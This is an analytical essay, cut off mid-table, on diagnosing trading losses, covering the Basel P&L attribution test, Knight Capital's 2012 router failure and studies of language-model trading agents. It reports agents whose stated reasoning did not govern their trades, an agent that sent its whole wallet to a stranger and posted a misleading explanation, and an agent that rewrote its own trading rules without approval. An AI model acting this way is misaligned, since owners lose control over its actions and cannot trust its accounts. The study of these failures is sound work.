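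An investigator could detect an error in the program's model of order fills by comparing the share of orders it predicted would fill with the share that did. If the shortfall occurs mainly when the program should have been first in the queue, the likely cause is how it models the exchange's rules rather than its price forecast.

Bodek complained to the SEC in 2011, and the exchange operator BATS Global Markets later paid a $14 million fine. The fine makes his account of the order types more credible, but it does not show how much of his firm's loss they caused.

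### The Basel profit-and-loss attribution test

Banks have a formal test for one kind of model error. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of an international set of banking rules, requires the test for any trading desk whose capital requirement the bank wants to calculate with its own risk model. The bank calculates each day's profit twice. Its trading system revalues the previous evening's positions at the new market prices, and its risk model estimates the profit on the same positions from the model's factors. Neither figure exactly matches the profit in the bank's accounts, which also includes fees and trades made during the day.

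The test applies two statistics to the latest 250 daily results, according to Numerix's software guide *P&L Attribution*. For the Spearman correlation, the bank ranks the days from worst to best by each system's results and measures how closely the two rankings agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two distributions of profits. If the trading system shows a loss of over $1 million on 20% of days and the risk model on 10%, the gap at that point is 0.10.

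| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 |
| Amber | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Above 0.12 |

The worse of the two results determines the zone, and a desk in the red zone has to use the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model.

The two statistics catch different errors. If the risk model always shows half the true profit or loss, it still ranks the days correctly, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But if profits are normally distributed, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is about 0.16, which puts the desk in the red zone. If the model shows the right distribution of profits but on the wrong days, only the correlation reveals the error.

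The test can separate a wrong model from bad luck much faster than a record of profits can, because both systems use the same day's market prices, and an unlucky fall in prices should produce a loss in both. Chance can still affect the result. If the two systems produced independent samples from the same distribution, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would exceed 0.09 about 26% of the time and 0.12 about 5% of the time. In a real test, the two profits should move closely together because they come from the same days, so a good model should cause false alarms much less often.

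However, the test checks only whether the risk model can explain a profit or loss after prices have moved. A desk could bet everything on a false forecast and stay in the green zone. A fund with positions like those held in August 2007 could also stay there if its risk model correctly converted price moves into losses but treated moves as large as that month's as impossible. The test also doesn't distinguish a badly designed model from a bug in a good one. A coding error like AXA Rosenberg's could cause a gap between the two systems, but someone would still have to read the code to find the error.

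### What would settle a disputed loss

Suppose a firm expected its strategy to have a Sharpe ratio of 1, and the strategy lost one standard deviation in a year. A worthless strategy is about 4.5 times as likely as a sound one to produce that result, so the loss is evidence that the strategy never worked. How likely that is also depends on what was known before the loss. If the firm would have put the chance that the strategy was worthless at 10%, based on its research log, the loss raises it to about 33%. If the chance was already 50% because the log showed hundreds of trials, the loss raises it to about 82%.

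The research log may therefore be more useful evidence than the losing year's results. It should include every version the researchers tried, the date they chose the final one, and the range of results they expected. The firm can also rerun the original backtest in another program. If the profit disappears when the commission is correct, the firm doesn't need to wait for more live results to identify the error.

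Checking the model's assumptions separately is often faster than waiting for a clear pattern in profits. Suppose the model forecasts an average trading cost of 0.05%, the true average is 0.08%, and the costs of individual trades have a standard deviation of 0.50%. A firm that makes 200 independent trades a day makes about 4,200 in a month. The standard error of the average cost is then about 0.008%, so the 0.03% gap is almost four standard errors. In practice, trades made at the same time tend to go well or badly together, so the firm may need several months of trades to detect the gap.

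There is no such shortcut for a strategy that makes a few large bets a year on its price forecasts. The firm might need four years of losses to reach two standard errors, and the market may change in the meantime. The average daily return of Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy fell from 0.44% in 2000 to 0.15% in 2006, before costs. Recent results alone are too few to rule out bad luck, but older results may come from a period when the strategy still worked.

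## Knight Capital in 2012 as a test case for execution faults

An execution fault should be easier to identify than a model error, because an investigator can compare the orders with the instructions instead of waiting years for a pattern in the results. The best-known example is the loss on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

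### From a retired function to 4 million trades

Knight's order router, SMARS, received parent orders from the firm's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to track the shares traded for each parent order and stop the child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.

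In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. The move accidentally disconnected the counter from Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on. Nobody noticed because Knight no longer used Power Peg and did not retest it.

Seven years later, Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the programme had won approval only a month earlier. Knight wrote new code for these orders and planned to delete Power Peg. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. Under the new design, "yes" would start the new code instead of Power Peg.

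From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the eight SMARS servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. On the missed server, setting the flag to "yes" would still start Power Peg.

Pre-market orders began to reach SMARS on the morning of 1 August. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, another of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing a reference to SMARS, with the error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

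When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders and continued after the parent orders were filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per parent order.

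Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 other stocks, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. Its own trading had also moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. Shares in a small company called Wizzard Software rose to $14.76 from the previous day's close of $3.50, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. The exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, so Knight had to close most of its positions in the market.

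Popper (2012) reported that Knight Capital lost $440 million when it sold the stocks it had bought by accident. Knight later put its trading losses at $457.6 million, plus $3.5 million in professional fees. The SEC's figure of over $460 million therefore seems to include the fees. Knight raised $400 million from investors within a week to stay in business and merged with a competitor the following year.

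### Seven servers as a comparison

People outside the firm first suspected other causes. According to the Daily Maverick, several market participants told reporters that Knight might have meant to fill the orders over the whole day but sent them in the first few minutes. The following month, WatersTechnology's *September 2012* (2012) still attributed the loss to an algorithm that traded in under an hour instead of over several days.

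In WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, Steve Woodyatt, the head of a trading software company, speculated instead that someone had wrongly instructed the program to "cross the spread", which means buying at the price sellers ask and selling at the price buyers offer. That would have been a misspecified objective. These explanations were reasonable guesses for people who could see only the trades.

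Knight's internal records point to an execution fault. Each customer's order stated how many shares to trade, so an investigator could apply the order test without relying on Knight's code or anyone's memory of what the code should do. SMARS failed the test because it kept trading after the parent orders were complete.

The other seven servers provide even better evidence, because they had the new code and handled the same kind of order correctly that morning. If the goal of filling these orders had been wrong, or if Knight had misjudged the market, those servers should have had trouble too. This comparison is close to a replay with only the code changed, and it avoids the main weakness of replaying a trading loss, which is having to guess how other traders would have responded.

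The SEC does not say how Knight divided orders among the servers, so the eighth may have received slightly different orders from the other seven. But no ordinary difference between orders would explain why a router kept filling orders that were already complete.

The fault also did not depend on a market forecast, since SMARS did not need to predict prices to determine when an order was complete. Knight's staff wrongly believed that all eight servers had the new code, but this was not a model error because the belief was about the firm's own system rather than the market.

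Bad luck is an unlikely explanation too. The shares Knight had bought were worth only about $350 million more than those it had sold, so a general market move would have had little effect on its loss. The S&P 500 fell 0.3% that day, which would have cost about $1 million on a holding of that size. Some of the 154 stocks may have moved against Knight for company-specific reasons, but Knight would not have held these positions if SMARS had stopped when it should have.

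### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the problem while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New orders still carried the flag, so these servers started running Power Peg as well.

Knight restored the old code, a common response to a problem after an update. This failed because the old code was safe only while no order carried the flag, and Knight kept sending it new orders that carried the flag. Disconnecting the eighth server would have stopped the fault, but staff first had to find out that only one server was affected. The trades were accumulating in an account that held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. They also did not use the 97 e-mails to diagnose the problem.

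One of Knight's own public explanations could likewise have led readers to think the new code was defective, although it had worked on every server that had it. In a filing on 9 August, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems After August 1* (2012), the firm linked the problem to "the installation that day of trading software" and said it had since removed the software.

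The failed repair rules out a problem peculiar to the eighth server, such as broken hardware. The other seven servers worked with the new code but ran Power Peg after Knight removed the new code.

The SEC does not say how much the repair added to the loss, or when in the 45 minutes it happened. If Knight had divided its orders evenly, the repair would have sent eight times as many new orders to Power Peg. That could have added a great deal to the loss if staff removed the code early, but much less if they removed it near the end.

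With a timestamped log for each server, an investigator could work out which trades came from the seven servers, but might not be able to work out how much the repair cost. If several servers were buying the same stock, each would have raised the price the others paid, so the costs would interact like the two faults in the $10 million example.

### The reused flag

Reusing the flag was a risky design decision, and the design was arguably at fault because the eighth server would probably never have started Power Peg if Knight had used a new flag. But the objective was not misspecified, because the seven servers that carried out the design exactly produced the result Knight wanted.

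The SEC (2013) named two "critical technology missteps", moving the counter in 2005 and installing the new code incorrectly in 2012. Power Peg would presumably have stopped after filling each order if the counter had still worked, and no order would have reached it if the technician had updated all eight servers. The loss therefore needed both mistakes, which fits the view that large losses have several causes. But both were execution faults, so having two causes does not make the category uncertain.

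### The missing controls

The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls on its market access, not for the bug itself. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the customers' orders were genuine, so they passed. Another control limited the prices at which SMARS could trade, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, such as the 212 customer orders.

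Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated. No automatic control stopped SMARS when the account passed that limit, and the unwanted positions eventually came to $6.65 billion. Knight also had no firm-wide exposure cap that could block orders.

Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits and sent no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when volume was high, so some of its reports that morning were inaccurate. Officials on the exchange's trading floor noticed the unusual trades and warned Knight, according to INSEAD Knowledge, but the firm did not stop the trading in time.

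Several other steps might have prevented the loss or reduced it:

| Missing step | What it might have done |
|---|---|
| Retesting Power Peg in 2005 | Revealed that the counter no longer worked |
| Having a second person check the installation | Revealed that one server still had the old code |
| Acting on the e-mails | Revealed the problem before the market opened |
| Automatically comparing orders entering and leaving SMARS | Stopped the trading soon after it went wrong |
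| Linking a cap on the firm's total exposure to its orders | Stopped the trading at the cap |

The automatic comparison would have worked much like the order test, but during trading instead of after the loss. Like the cap, it would have acted only after SMARS started to depart from its specification.

The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011. They were just as weak on 31 July 2012, when SMARS did not flood the market with orders. The next morning it did, because orders with the flag reached a server with the old code. The immediate cause was therefore the departure from the specification, while the inadequate controls explain how the fault became so expensive.

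A working cap might have limited Knight's loss to a few million dollars, which supports the several-causes view if the size of the loss is what needs explaining. But adding the cap alone would not have fixed the router, which could not detect when an order was complete.

### The $7.5 million loss in 2011

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million to an execution fault in October 2011. It had used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to quote prices on Monday morning, when the desk was supposed to use live data.

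Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a test-data check to its checklist for such exercises. None of these changes would have stopped SMARS the following year. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the problem that had occurred, without asking whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system.

Knight seems to have understood what went wrong in 2011, yet less than ten months later it suffered a much larger loss from another execution fault. Correctly classifying a loss as an execution fault will not help a firm much if it then looks only for the same mistake.

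### Does the SEC's account explain the accident?

The strongest criticism of the SEC's account comes from John Allspaw, who works in web operations. His *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) argues that the SEC's account shows which rules Knight broke but does not explain the accident. An explanation has to show why people's actions made sense to them at the time, which a list of what they failed to do cannot show.

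Allspaw wanted to know why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the new code, whether staff had seen similar e-mails before, and why they thought removing the new code would help. The SEC's account does not answer these questions. He also noted that trading has no independent accident investigator like the one for US aviation, so the public has to rely on a regulator whose job is to identify violations.

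Allspaw is right that this leaves a large gap. If Knight's installation software had wrongly reported that all eight servers were up to date, for example, the firm would need to fix that software, and telling technicians to be more careful would do little good. But calling the failure an execution fault is a claim about what the system did, which an investigator can establish without knowing why the technician missed a server. Allspaw does not dispute the technical facts behind that claim.

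Allspaw's objection to imagining what people should have done also applies less to the comparison between servers, because the seven servers with the new code really existed. He asks whether anyone would think Knight so careless if it had lost only $1,000. They probably wouldn't, but the failure would still have been an execution fault.

The article also quotes Leveson on accidents in which working components interact in surprising ways. Knight's accident partly fits that description, since the eighth server ran the code installed on it. But that code, Power Peg, could no longer stop when an order was complete, and Knight had meant to replace it. The interaction was surprising because the designers were mistaken about what system they had.

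Hindsight is a bigger problem for the SEC's judgement of the controls. A reader who signed as JC replied that the regulator had required such controls in 2010, two years before the accident. Allspaw answered that the rule requires only "appropriate" limits, and that ten firms would define the word in ten different ways. His point makes it hard to say exactly where Knight should have set its limits, but it is a weaker defence of the $2 million limit, which Knight had chosen itself and did not enforce automatically.

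### Why few losses are this clear

Investigators could compare Knight's faulty server with seven sound ones. Most losses allow no such comparison, because a fund usually runs one version of a strategy at a time and nobody can see how a correct version would have traded on the same day. Knight's customers had also specified exact numbers of shares, whereas a fund's program may calculate how much to buy. An investigator then needs a precise specification of how the program should calculate that amount.

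The size of the error also made it unusually obvious. If Power Peg had traded 1% too many shares, Knight might have mistaken the extra cost for normal market impact. AXA Rosenberg's coding error went unnoticed for about two years, partly because its effects looked like ordinary investment results. Knight's loss became famous because it was extreme, so it is weak evidence of how often execution faults cause losses or how often firms correctly identify them.

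Even detailed records may not establish the cause when many firms are involved. Min and Borch describe how prices of US Treasury notes soared for about six minutes in October 2014 and then fell back just as quickly. Officials had data on individual participants' trades, but their report found no "clear, single cause", according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*. Explaining a move in a whole market is harder than explaining one firm's loss, and the officials had no similar market without the disturbance to compare it with.

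A firm can sometimes compare new code with old by installing the new code on only some of its servers. Knight installed its code in stages but still missed the problem, probably because the new programme had not started, so no orders carried the flag and the servers with the old code behaved normally. The comparison became useful only on 1 August, when the servers began to receive orders with the flag.

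## Whether the distinction holds when a language model does the trading

An investigator of Knight's loss could inspect the customers' orders, the router's code and the eight servers separately. Separate inspection may be impossible when the trader is a language model agent, a program that reads and writes text and can use tools, for example to send orders. The same model may interpret the owner's goal, forecast the market and write the order, without separate code for any of these steps.

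Suppose an owner gives an agent $20,000 and tells it to grow the money without taking silly risks. The agent spends $8,000 on shares in one chipmaker. The shares fall 15%, and the account loses $1,200. A conventional system would probably have a coded limit on holdings in one company and a figure for the share's volatility. With the agent, the investigator may have only the owner's instruction and the record of the trade. The agent may have misread the instruction, or the instruction may have been too vague to rule out the purchase. The agent may have treated a 15% fall as nearly impossible, or it may have judged the risk correctly and been unlucky.

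The earlier definitions still apply. If the owner's words ruled out the purchase, there was an execution fault, even if no line of code was wrong. If the words allowed it but the owner would have rejected it beforehand, the objective was misspecified. But the phrase "silly risks" neither clearly rules out the purchase nor clearly allows it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether putting 40% of an account in one share is silly, and the order test cannot settle that disagreement.

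An agent's documentation may not help much either. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) checked the released code of seven academic trading agents and found that four lacked a component that their paper or documentation described.

### Sorting errors in two benchmarks

Some mistakes are easy to classify even when one model makes every decision. In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave language models $100,000 of simulated money to trade 20 large US stocks over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. Each morning the model received its holdings, opening prices and recent news. It could request more data on some of the stocks before choosing whether to increase, reduce or hold each position.

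Chen and colleagues counted arithmetic errors, in which the model miscalculated a number of shares, and schema errors, in which its answer did not follow the required format. Both are execution faults, and an investigator can find them without knowing why the model ordered the shares. If the model allocates $5,000 to a $250 share and orders 25 shares instead of 20, the calculation is wrong regardless of how the share price moves afterwards.

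Models trained to reason at length before answering made fewer arithmetic errors than the others but more schema errors. A single error count would not have shown this difference, and the two kinds of error need different fixes.

The benchmark did not sort losses that came from bad decisions, which are harder to classify, but it did show that variation in a model's answers adds another source of luck. Chen and colleagues ran each test three times on identical market data. On the same 20 stocks, the returns of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points between runs, so one run could lose money and another make money for that reason alone. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the spread is large compared with the models' average returns, none of which exceeded 2.5% in the main test.

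An investigator has more to inspect when the language model writes a trading program instead of trading directly. In *QuantCode-Bench*, Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 400 descriptions of trading strategies, nearly half of them from Reddit. They checked in turn whether each program compiled, ran on past data and placed at least one trade. Another language model then judged whether the program matched the description. In a second version of the test, a model that failed received an error report and could try again, up to a limit of ten.

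| Result, averaged over all models | First attempt | After repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 48.2% | 81.8% |
| Traded but did not match the description | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Ran but placed no trades | 17.8% | 4.7% |
| Failed to run on past data | 26.8% | 7.9% |
| Did not compile, or never finished reasoning | 4.5% | – |

Programs that did not match the description made up only about 5% of the failures on the first attempt. Khoroshilov and colleagues report that such programs made up 23.7% of those still failing at the end, but the figures in the table imply about 31%. They conclude that feedback repairs technical errors well but helps much less when a model has misunderstood the task.

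The direction of the change is convincing, but some of the change results from the order of the checks. A program that crashes never reaches the judge, so a misreading can stay hidden until the model repairs the crash. This probably explains why mismatches doubled as a share of all programs even though the models had more chances. The researchers also report that failures with no trades grew from 17.8% to 23.7%, but the two figures have different bases. As a share of failures, programs with no trades fell from about 34% on the first attempt to 23.7%.

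A failed check does not always identify the cause. A program that crashes or ignores a clear description has an execution fault. But Khoroshilov and colleagues found that vague, conversational descriptions were often harder for models than formal ones, and in those cases the description may be to blame. A program that never trades may contain a coding mistake, or it may correctly require a condition that never occurred in the data. The judge can also miss subtle differences. The benchmark did not measure profit, so it cannot help separate model errors from bad luck.

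### The incident record of AllPath

Zhang (2026) describes faults in AllPath, a personal trading agent that ran for weeks. It has operated since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses live prices but no real money. Its design restores some of the missing separation. Each strategy is a file containing the reasons for a position, rules for buying and selling, and a status such as "draft" or "active". Ordinary code checks the rules against market prices. A language model talks to the operator. Each night it also reviews the day's trading and may propose changes to the files.

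One file allowed the agent to buy more Nvidia shares only while their weight in the account was below 12. The 12 was meant as a percentage, but AllPath measured weights as decimals. Even if the account had held nothing but Nvidia, the shares' weight would have been 1, so the cap could never block a purchase. The nightly review found the mistake, and the operator approved the correction.

The code applied the rule exactly as written, so this was a misspecified objective, like the Citigroup trader's entry in the wrong field, unless the rule was copied incorrectly. Zhang says the strategy had recently been transcribed. If an earlier version stated the limit correctly, the mistake was made in copying and was an execution fault. AXA Rosenberg's programmers made a similar mistake when they confused percentages with decimals after the firm had decided how to weight the risks.

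Another problem arose when AllPath tried to trade options while the market was closed. The broker's system sent replies that signalled success but contained no order number. AllPath logged the nonexistent orders as submitted and used up five rules that could each fire only once. Execution fault is the better label for this, because the rules were presumably meant to lead to real orders and AllPath mishandled a reply it had received. The code also relied on a false assumption about another firm's system, as Haim Bodek's software did when it relied on the exchange's published rules, but the false assumption in Bodek's case was about how the market would treat an order.

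For several days, all four of the operator's live strategies had the status "draft", so the code did not monitor them. Their stop-losses were off, but every screen displayed the strategies normally. The code followed the status, so the objective was misspecified. If the specification required the screens to show whether a strategy was being monitored, the display also had an execution fault. Zhang fixed the problem by adding a permanent "not monitored" label, which suggests that nobody had specified one before.

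The operator also rejected two of the agent's proposals. Chip shares had risen too high for the agent to buy under its rules, so it proposed buying closer to the current price. Both proposals passed every automatic check, but the operator believed that the chip industry moves in cycles and that prices would come back down.

This was a disagreement about a forecast, so one side, possibly the operator, may have been making a model error, but there was no trade to test either view. The two might also have differed about the goal, if the operator minded missing a rally less than paying too much. The explanation is weak evidence because the operator recorded it on 12 September, about two to three weeks after the rejections.

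Zhang's evidence comes from one system over seven and a half weeks, and its operator co-wrote the paper. The paper does not report the account's return, so readers cannot tell which faults would have been expensive. Three of these four episodes arose in the files, settings and ordinary code around the language model, where the categories should work best. They provide less evidence about an agent that leaves everything to the model.

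AllPath later gave its model more freedom. From 27 August, the nightly review could change the rules without approval, and it made 56 revisions in five weeks. An order might then match the rules file but depart from what the operator had asked for, because the agent had rewritten the file. An investigator would have to compare the order with the version in force at the time, and that version with the operator's last instruction, which is possible because AllPath keeps every version. The operator eventually removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added on its own, though Zhang notes that removing a rule does not prove it was wrong.

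### Conflicting and missing instructions

An owner may give an agent contradictory instructions. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), Barton, Constantakis and colleagues studied two trading platforms built by their own laboratory. On both, owners set sliders for risk, trading frequency and other settings, and could also describe a strategy in words. On DX Terminal Pro, which traded real cryptocurrency, the sliders limited what the text could achieve. On its successor, DXAP, where most accounts used simulated money, agents often traded far more than the frequency slider allowed if the owner called for it in the text.

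Suppose an owner sets the slider to its lowest level, writes "trade every chance you get", and loses money on hundreds of small trades. If the designers had specified that the slider was binding, the agent had an execution fault. If nobody had decided which instruction took priority, no order could have satisfied both, and the objective was misspecified. An investigator can't tell which label applies by examining the agent, because that depends on what the designers had decided.

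Owners also leave some choices unspecified, and the model or the software around it then determines them. About 78% of the positions that DXAP agents opened were bets on a rising price, compared with about 60% for ordinary traders on the same exchange. The agents also saw a short list of the contracts that had recently moved the most. They chose the third-biggest gainer, the last one shown, 290 times and the fourth-biggest, which was not shown, 160 times. Barton and colleagues attribute this difference to the list because they found nothing in market conditions that would explain it.

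Presumably no owner wanted a contract chosen because it fitted on the screen. The instructions permitted such a trade, so if it loses money through a risk the owner would have rejected beforehand, the objective was misspecified. The owner's instruction could be rewritten, but changing the list might work better, and someone who examined only the instruction and the order would not think of that.

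### Lobstar Wilde's lost tokens

A February 2026 case involved a transfer rather than a trade, but the same tests apply. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet. Its goal was to turn $50,000 into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Within days, a stranger asked it online for 4 SOL, about $300 in cryptocurrency, to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent him its entire holding of 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens. SolanaFloor valued them at about $441,000, while the title of DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* gave a lower figure.

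Pash's explanation comes mainly from second-hand reports. According to BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026), he wrote that the agent had lost its conversation record in a crash and forgotten that it already held tokens set aside for its creator. DEXTools adds that the agent mistook the whole balance for tokens it had just bought. An onlooker quoted by HODL FM suggested instead that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misplaced the decimal point.

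Pash's account fits the facts better. The agent sent its entire balance, which would be a coincidence if it had got the amount wrong by a factor of 1,000, but is what we would expect if it mistook that balance for a small new purchase. Pash also had access to the agent's records, although he had an interest in how people judged his work.

Under either explanation, the agent tried to send a small gift and sent everything, which is an execution fault. Its error was about its own wallet, not the market, much as Knight's staff were mistaken about their servers. We can therefore be fairly confident of the category even though the mechanism is disputed. Pash would still need to know the mechanism to repair the agent, because correcting the unit conversion would not help if the agent had lost track of its holdings.

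Whether the agent should have given away any money is a separate question. If Pash had told it only to make money, even a correct gift of $300 would have been hard to reconcile with that goal.

### Are an agent's stated reasons evidence of the cause?

The agent posted an explanation that it had tried to send "four dollars", but the man had asked for four SOL, worth about 75 times as much. The explanation may have been a joke, but it would have misled an investigator who took it literally.

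Many trading agents write out their reasons before they act, which seems to be a great advantage over conventional software. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) argues for using this text because agents record their plans in files, whereas researchers who study human investors see the information and the trade but have to guess at the reasoning. The paper also acknowledges that researchers must first verify that the text reflects what governs the trades.

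Barton and colleagues found a case in which the distinction did not hold. DXAP agents traded with borrowed money, so a large enough price fall would make the exchange close the position and take most of the owner's stake. The laboratory told agents to calculate how far the price could move before this happened. The agents stated that distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and chose the same position sizes as when they didn't state it. The median position was five times the owner's stake in both calm and volatile markets. The risk slider affected this multiple far more than market conditions did.

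Agents that stated the distance had 5.8% of their positions closed by force, compared with 1.2% for the rest. Agents may have been more likely to write the calculation when they were about to take a big risk, so the difference does not show that the calculation did harm. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the calculation that the agent had adjusted its position to the danger.

Stated reasons can also repeat false information. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, gave agents reports on their own past trading, some true and some with the same layout but invented figures. In a further test, an agent that had traded without trouble received a report of repeated violations and rejected orders. Xue found that false reports could make agents too cautious, although the effects of feedback differed between models. An agent might then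 write that it was selling because the market kept rejecting its orders. Although false, this explanation would be a good guide to what had influenced the model, and the investigator could trace the fault to the software that produced the report.

Sometimes the cause of a loss does not appear in the text a model writes. Xue also had two leading models divide money among 51 US stocks. The models argued for each company separately and put large amounts into pairs of stocks that tended to rise and fall together, until the risk software reduced the positions. If both stocks in a pair had fallen, the loss would have come partly from treating one large bet as two smaller ones, and an investigator could have found nothing wrong with any of the arguments.

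Conversely, a forecast that appears in the text may have had no effect on the trade. If an agent forecasts a rise, buys and loses money, the forecast was a cause only if a different forecast would have changed the order. The investigator can test this by replaying the same situation to the agent with a corrected forecast.

A single replay is not enough to test whether the forecast led to the purchase, because a language model may give a different answer to the same input. Suppose the agent makes the losing purchase in 40 of 100 replays with the original forecast, and in 10 of 100 with the corrected one. The gap is about five standard errors, so the forecast clearly matters. With only five replays of each, the same gap would be only slightly more than one standard error. Even the larger test shows only that the original forecast made the purchase more likely, since the agent sometimes buys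 with the corrected forecast too.

Replays of this kind are practical. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations recorded on their platforms with several leading models. They found no statistically detectable difference in decision quality, although some models repeated their choices much more consistently than others. Replacing the model would therefore probably not have prevented most of the fleet's losses.

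### Automated failure attribution

An agent's record can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. In the usual test, a program receives the transcript of a failed task and must name the responsible agent and step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the correct step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail.

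Finding the agent that made a mistake is easier than finding the step where it happened. If a forecasting agent writes steps 2, 7 and 12 and makes its mistake at step 7, a program that picks step 12 has the right agent but the wrong step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score that accepts any answer within a fixed number of steps of the right one.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tested three ways of using a language model to find the step that caused a failure. The model read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved the part left to search. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that even leading models were very poor at finding the step, and that the best later systems are still only modestly accurate. *StepFinder* (2026) reports significantly better results on Who&When with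 a smaller program that scores how unusual each step is. However, the methods it beat were weak, so the improvement does not make the program reliable enough to decide who pays for a loss.

Trading adds two difficulties that higher accuracy would not remove. These benchmarks accept only one step as the answer, so they cannot represent a loss that required two faults, such as one caused by the paired faulty messages in *CausalLoss-Fin*. They also contain only failed tasks, whereas a sound strategy may lose money on 45 trades in 100. A program that always names a faulty step would wrongly report a fault for each of those losses, so an investigator would have to rule out an ordinary loss before using it.

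Huo and colleagues describe a more promising method, AgentRx. A language model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy, the system checks every step against them, and another model then judges the cause of the failure. Checking steps against rules is close to the order test. In trading, the owner or the firm could write many of the rules themselves, such as a maximum position in one company, so the check would depend less on a model's inference about what they wanted.

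### The records an investigator would need

For the $20,000 account, four records would do most of the work:

| Record | What it could show about the $8,000 purchase |
|---|---|
| The instruction as given | Whether the owner had set a limit, such as 25% of the account in one company |
| The forecast before the trade | How likely the agent thought a 15% fall was |
| The order sent | Whether the agent asked for $8,000 of shares or a tool changed the amount |
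| The broker's reply | Whether the order was filled, when, and at what price |

The instruction has to include everything the agent received, such as slider settings, notes from earlier sessions and any text the developers added. Barton and colleagues match each past trade to the settings and prompt template used in that turn, not the current ones. If the instruction included a 25% limit, the purchase was an execution fault, and the investigator could establish that without knowing the agent's reasons.

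If there was no limit, the forecast matters. Suppose the agent had put the chance of a 15% fall at 5%. One fall proves little, but if 20 of 100 similar and mostly independent purchases fell that far, the forecasts were clearly too low. Replays could then test whether the agent had relied on them. If the forecasts were sound, the remaining question is whether the owner would have accepted a 5% chance of losing $1,200 or more.

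The order and the broker's reply need separate entries. AllPath's screens once showed the time of an order, 4:27 p.m. on a Monday, as the time of the trade. The broker filled the order at 9:34 the next morning, and the operator misunderstood what had happened for 17 hours. An investigator who made the same mistake would compare the forecast with the wrong prices. AllPath's log also listed the five option orders without order numbers as submitted, and only the broker's replies showed that there was no market activity to investigate.

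## Whether each cause needs its own safeguard

To prevent further losses, a firm has to choose between a separate safeguard for each cause and a few limits that stop trading whatever the cause. European law starts from separate safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets rules for firms that trade by algorithm, and the Commission wrote in the preamble that "Different types of risks should be addressed by different types of controls."

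### What each check misses

Every check compares two things, so it misses faults in anything else. Testing compares the code with the specification. The program in the earlier example, which sold 1,000,000 shares in a day when the fund's owner had weeks, would have passed every test because it matched its specification.

Validation on past data compares a model's forecasts with what the market did. In 2012, a technician at Knight Capital missed a server when installing new code. Validation would not have caught this, because a backtest runs on a research computer with one copy of the code.

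In a staged release, a firm starts with a few small trades and compares the program's live behaviour with what its developers expected. This can reveal bugs that no test computer would show, but only under the conditions that occur during the trial. If a crisis happens once every ten years, a one-month trial has less than a 1% chance of including the start of one. Small trades also don't show how far larger orders would move the price. Under the square-root law, an order 100 times as large moves it about ten times as far.

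The trading agent AllPath also needed more than one check. Its nightly review found the faulty position cap, and its operator rejected two proposals that had passed every automatic check.

The case for separate safeguards leads to a different set of measures for each cause:

| Cause | Preventive check | Warning sign during trading | Repair afterwards |
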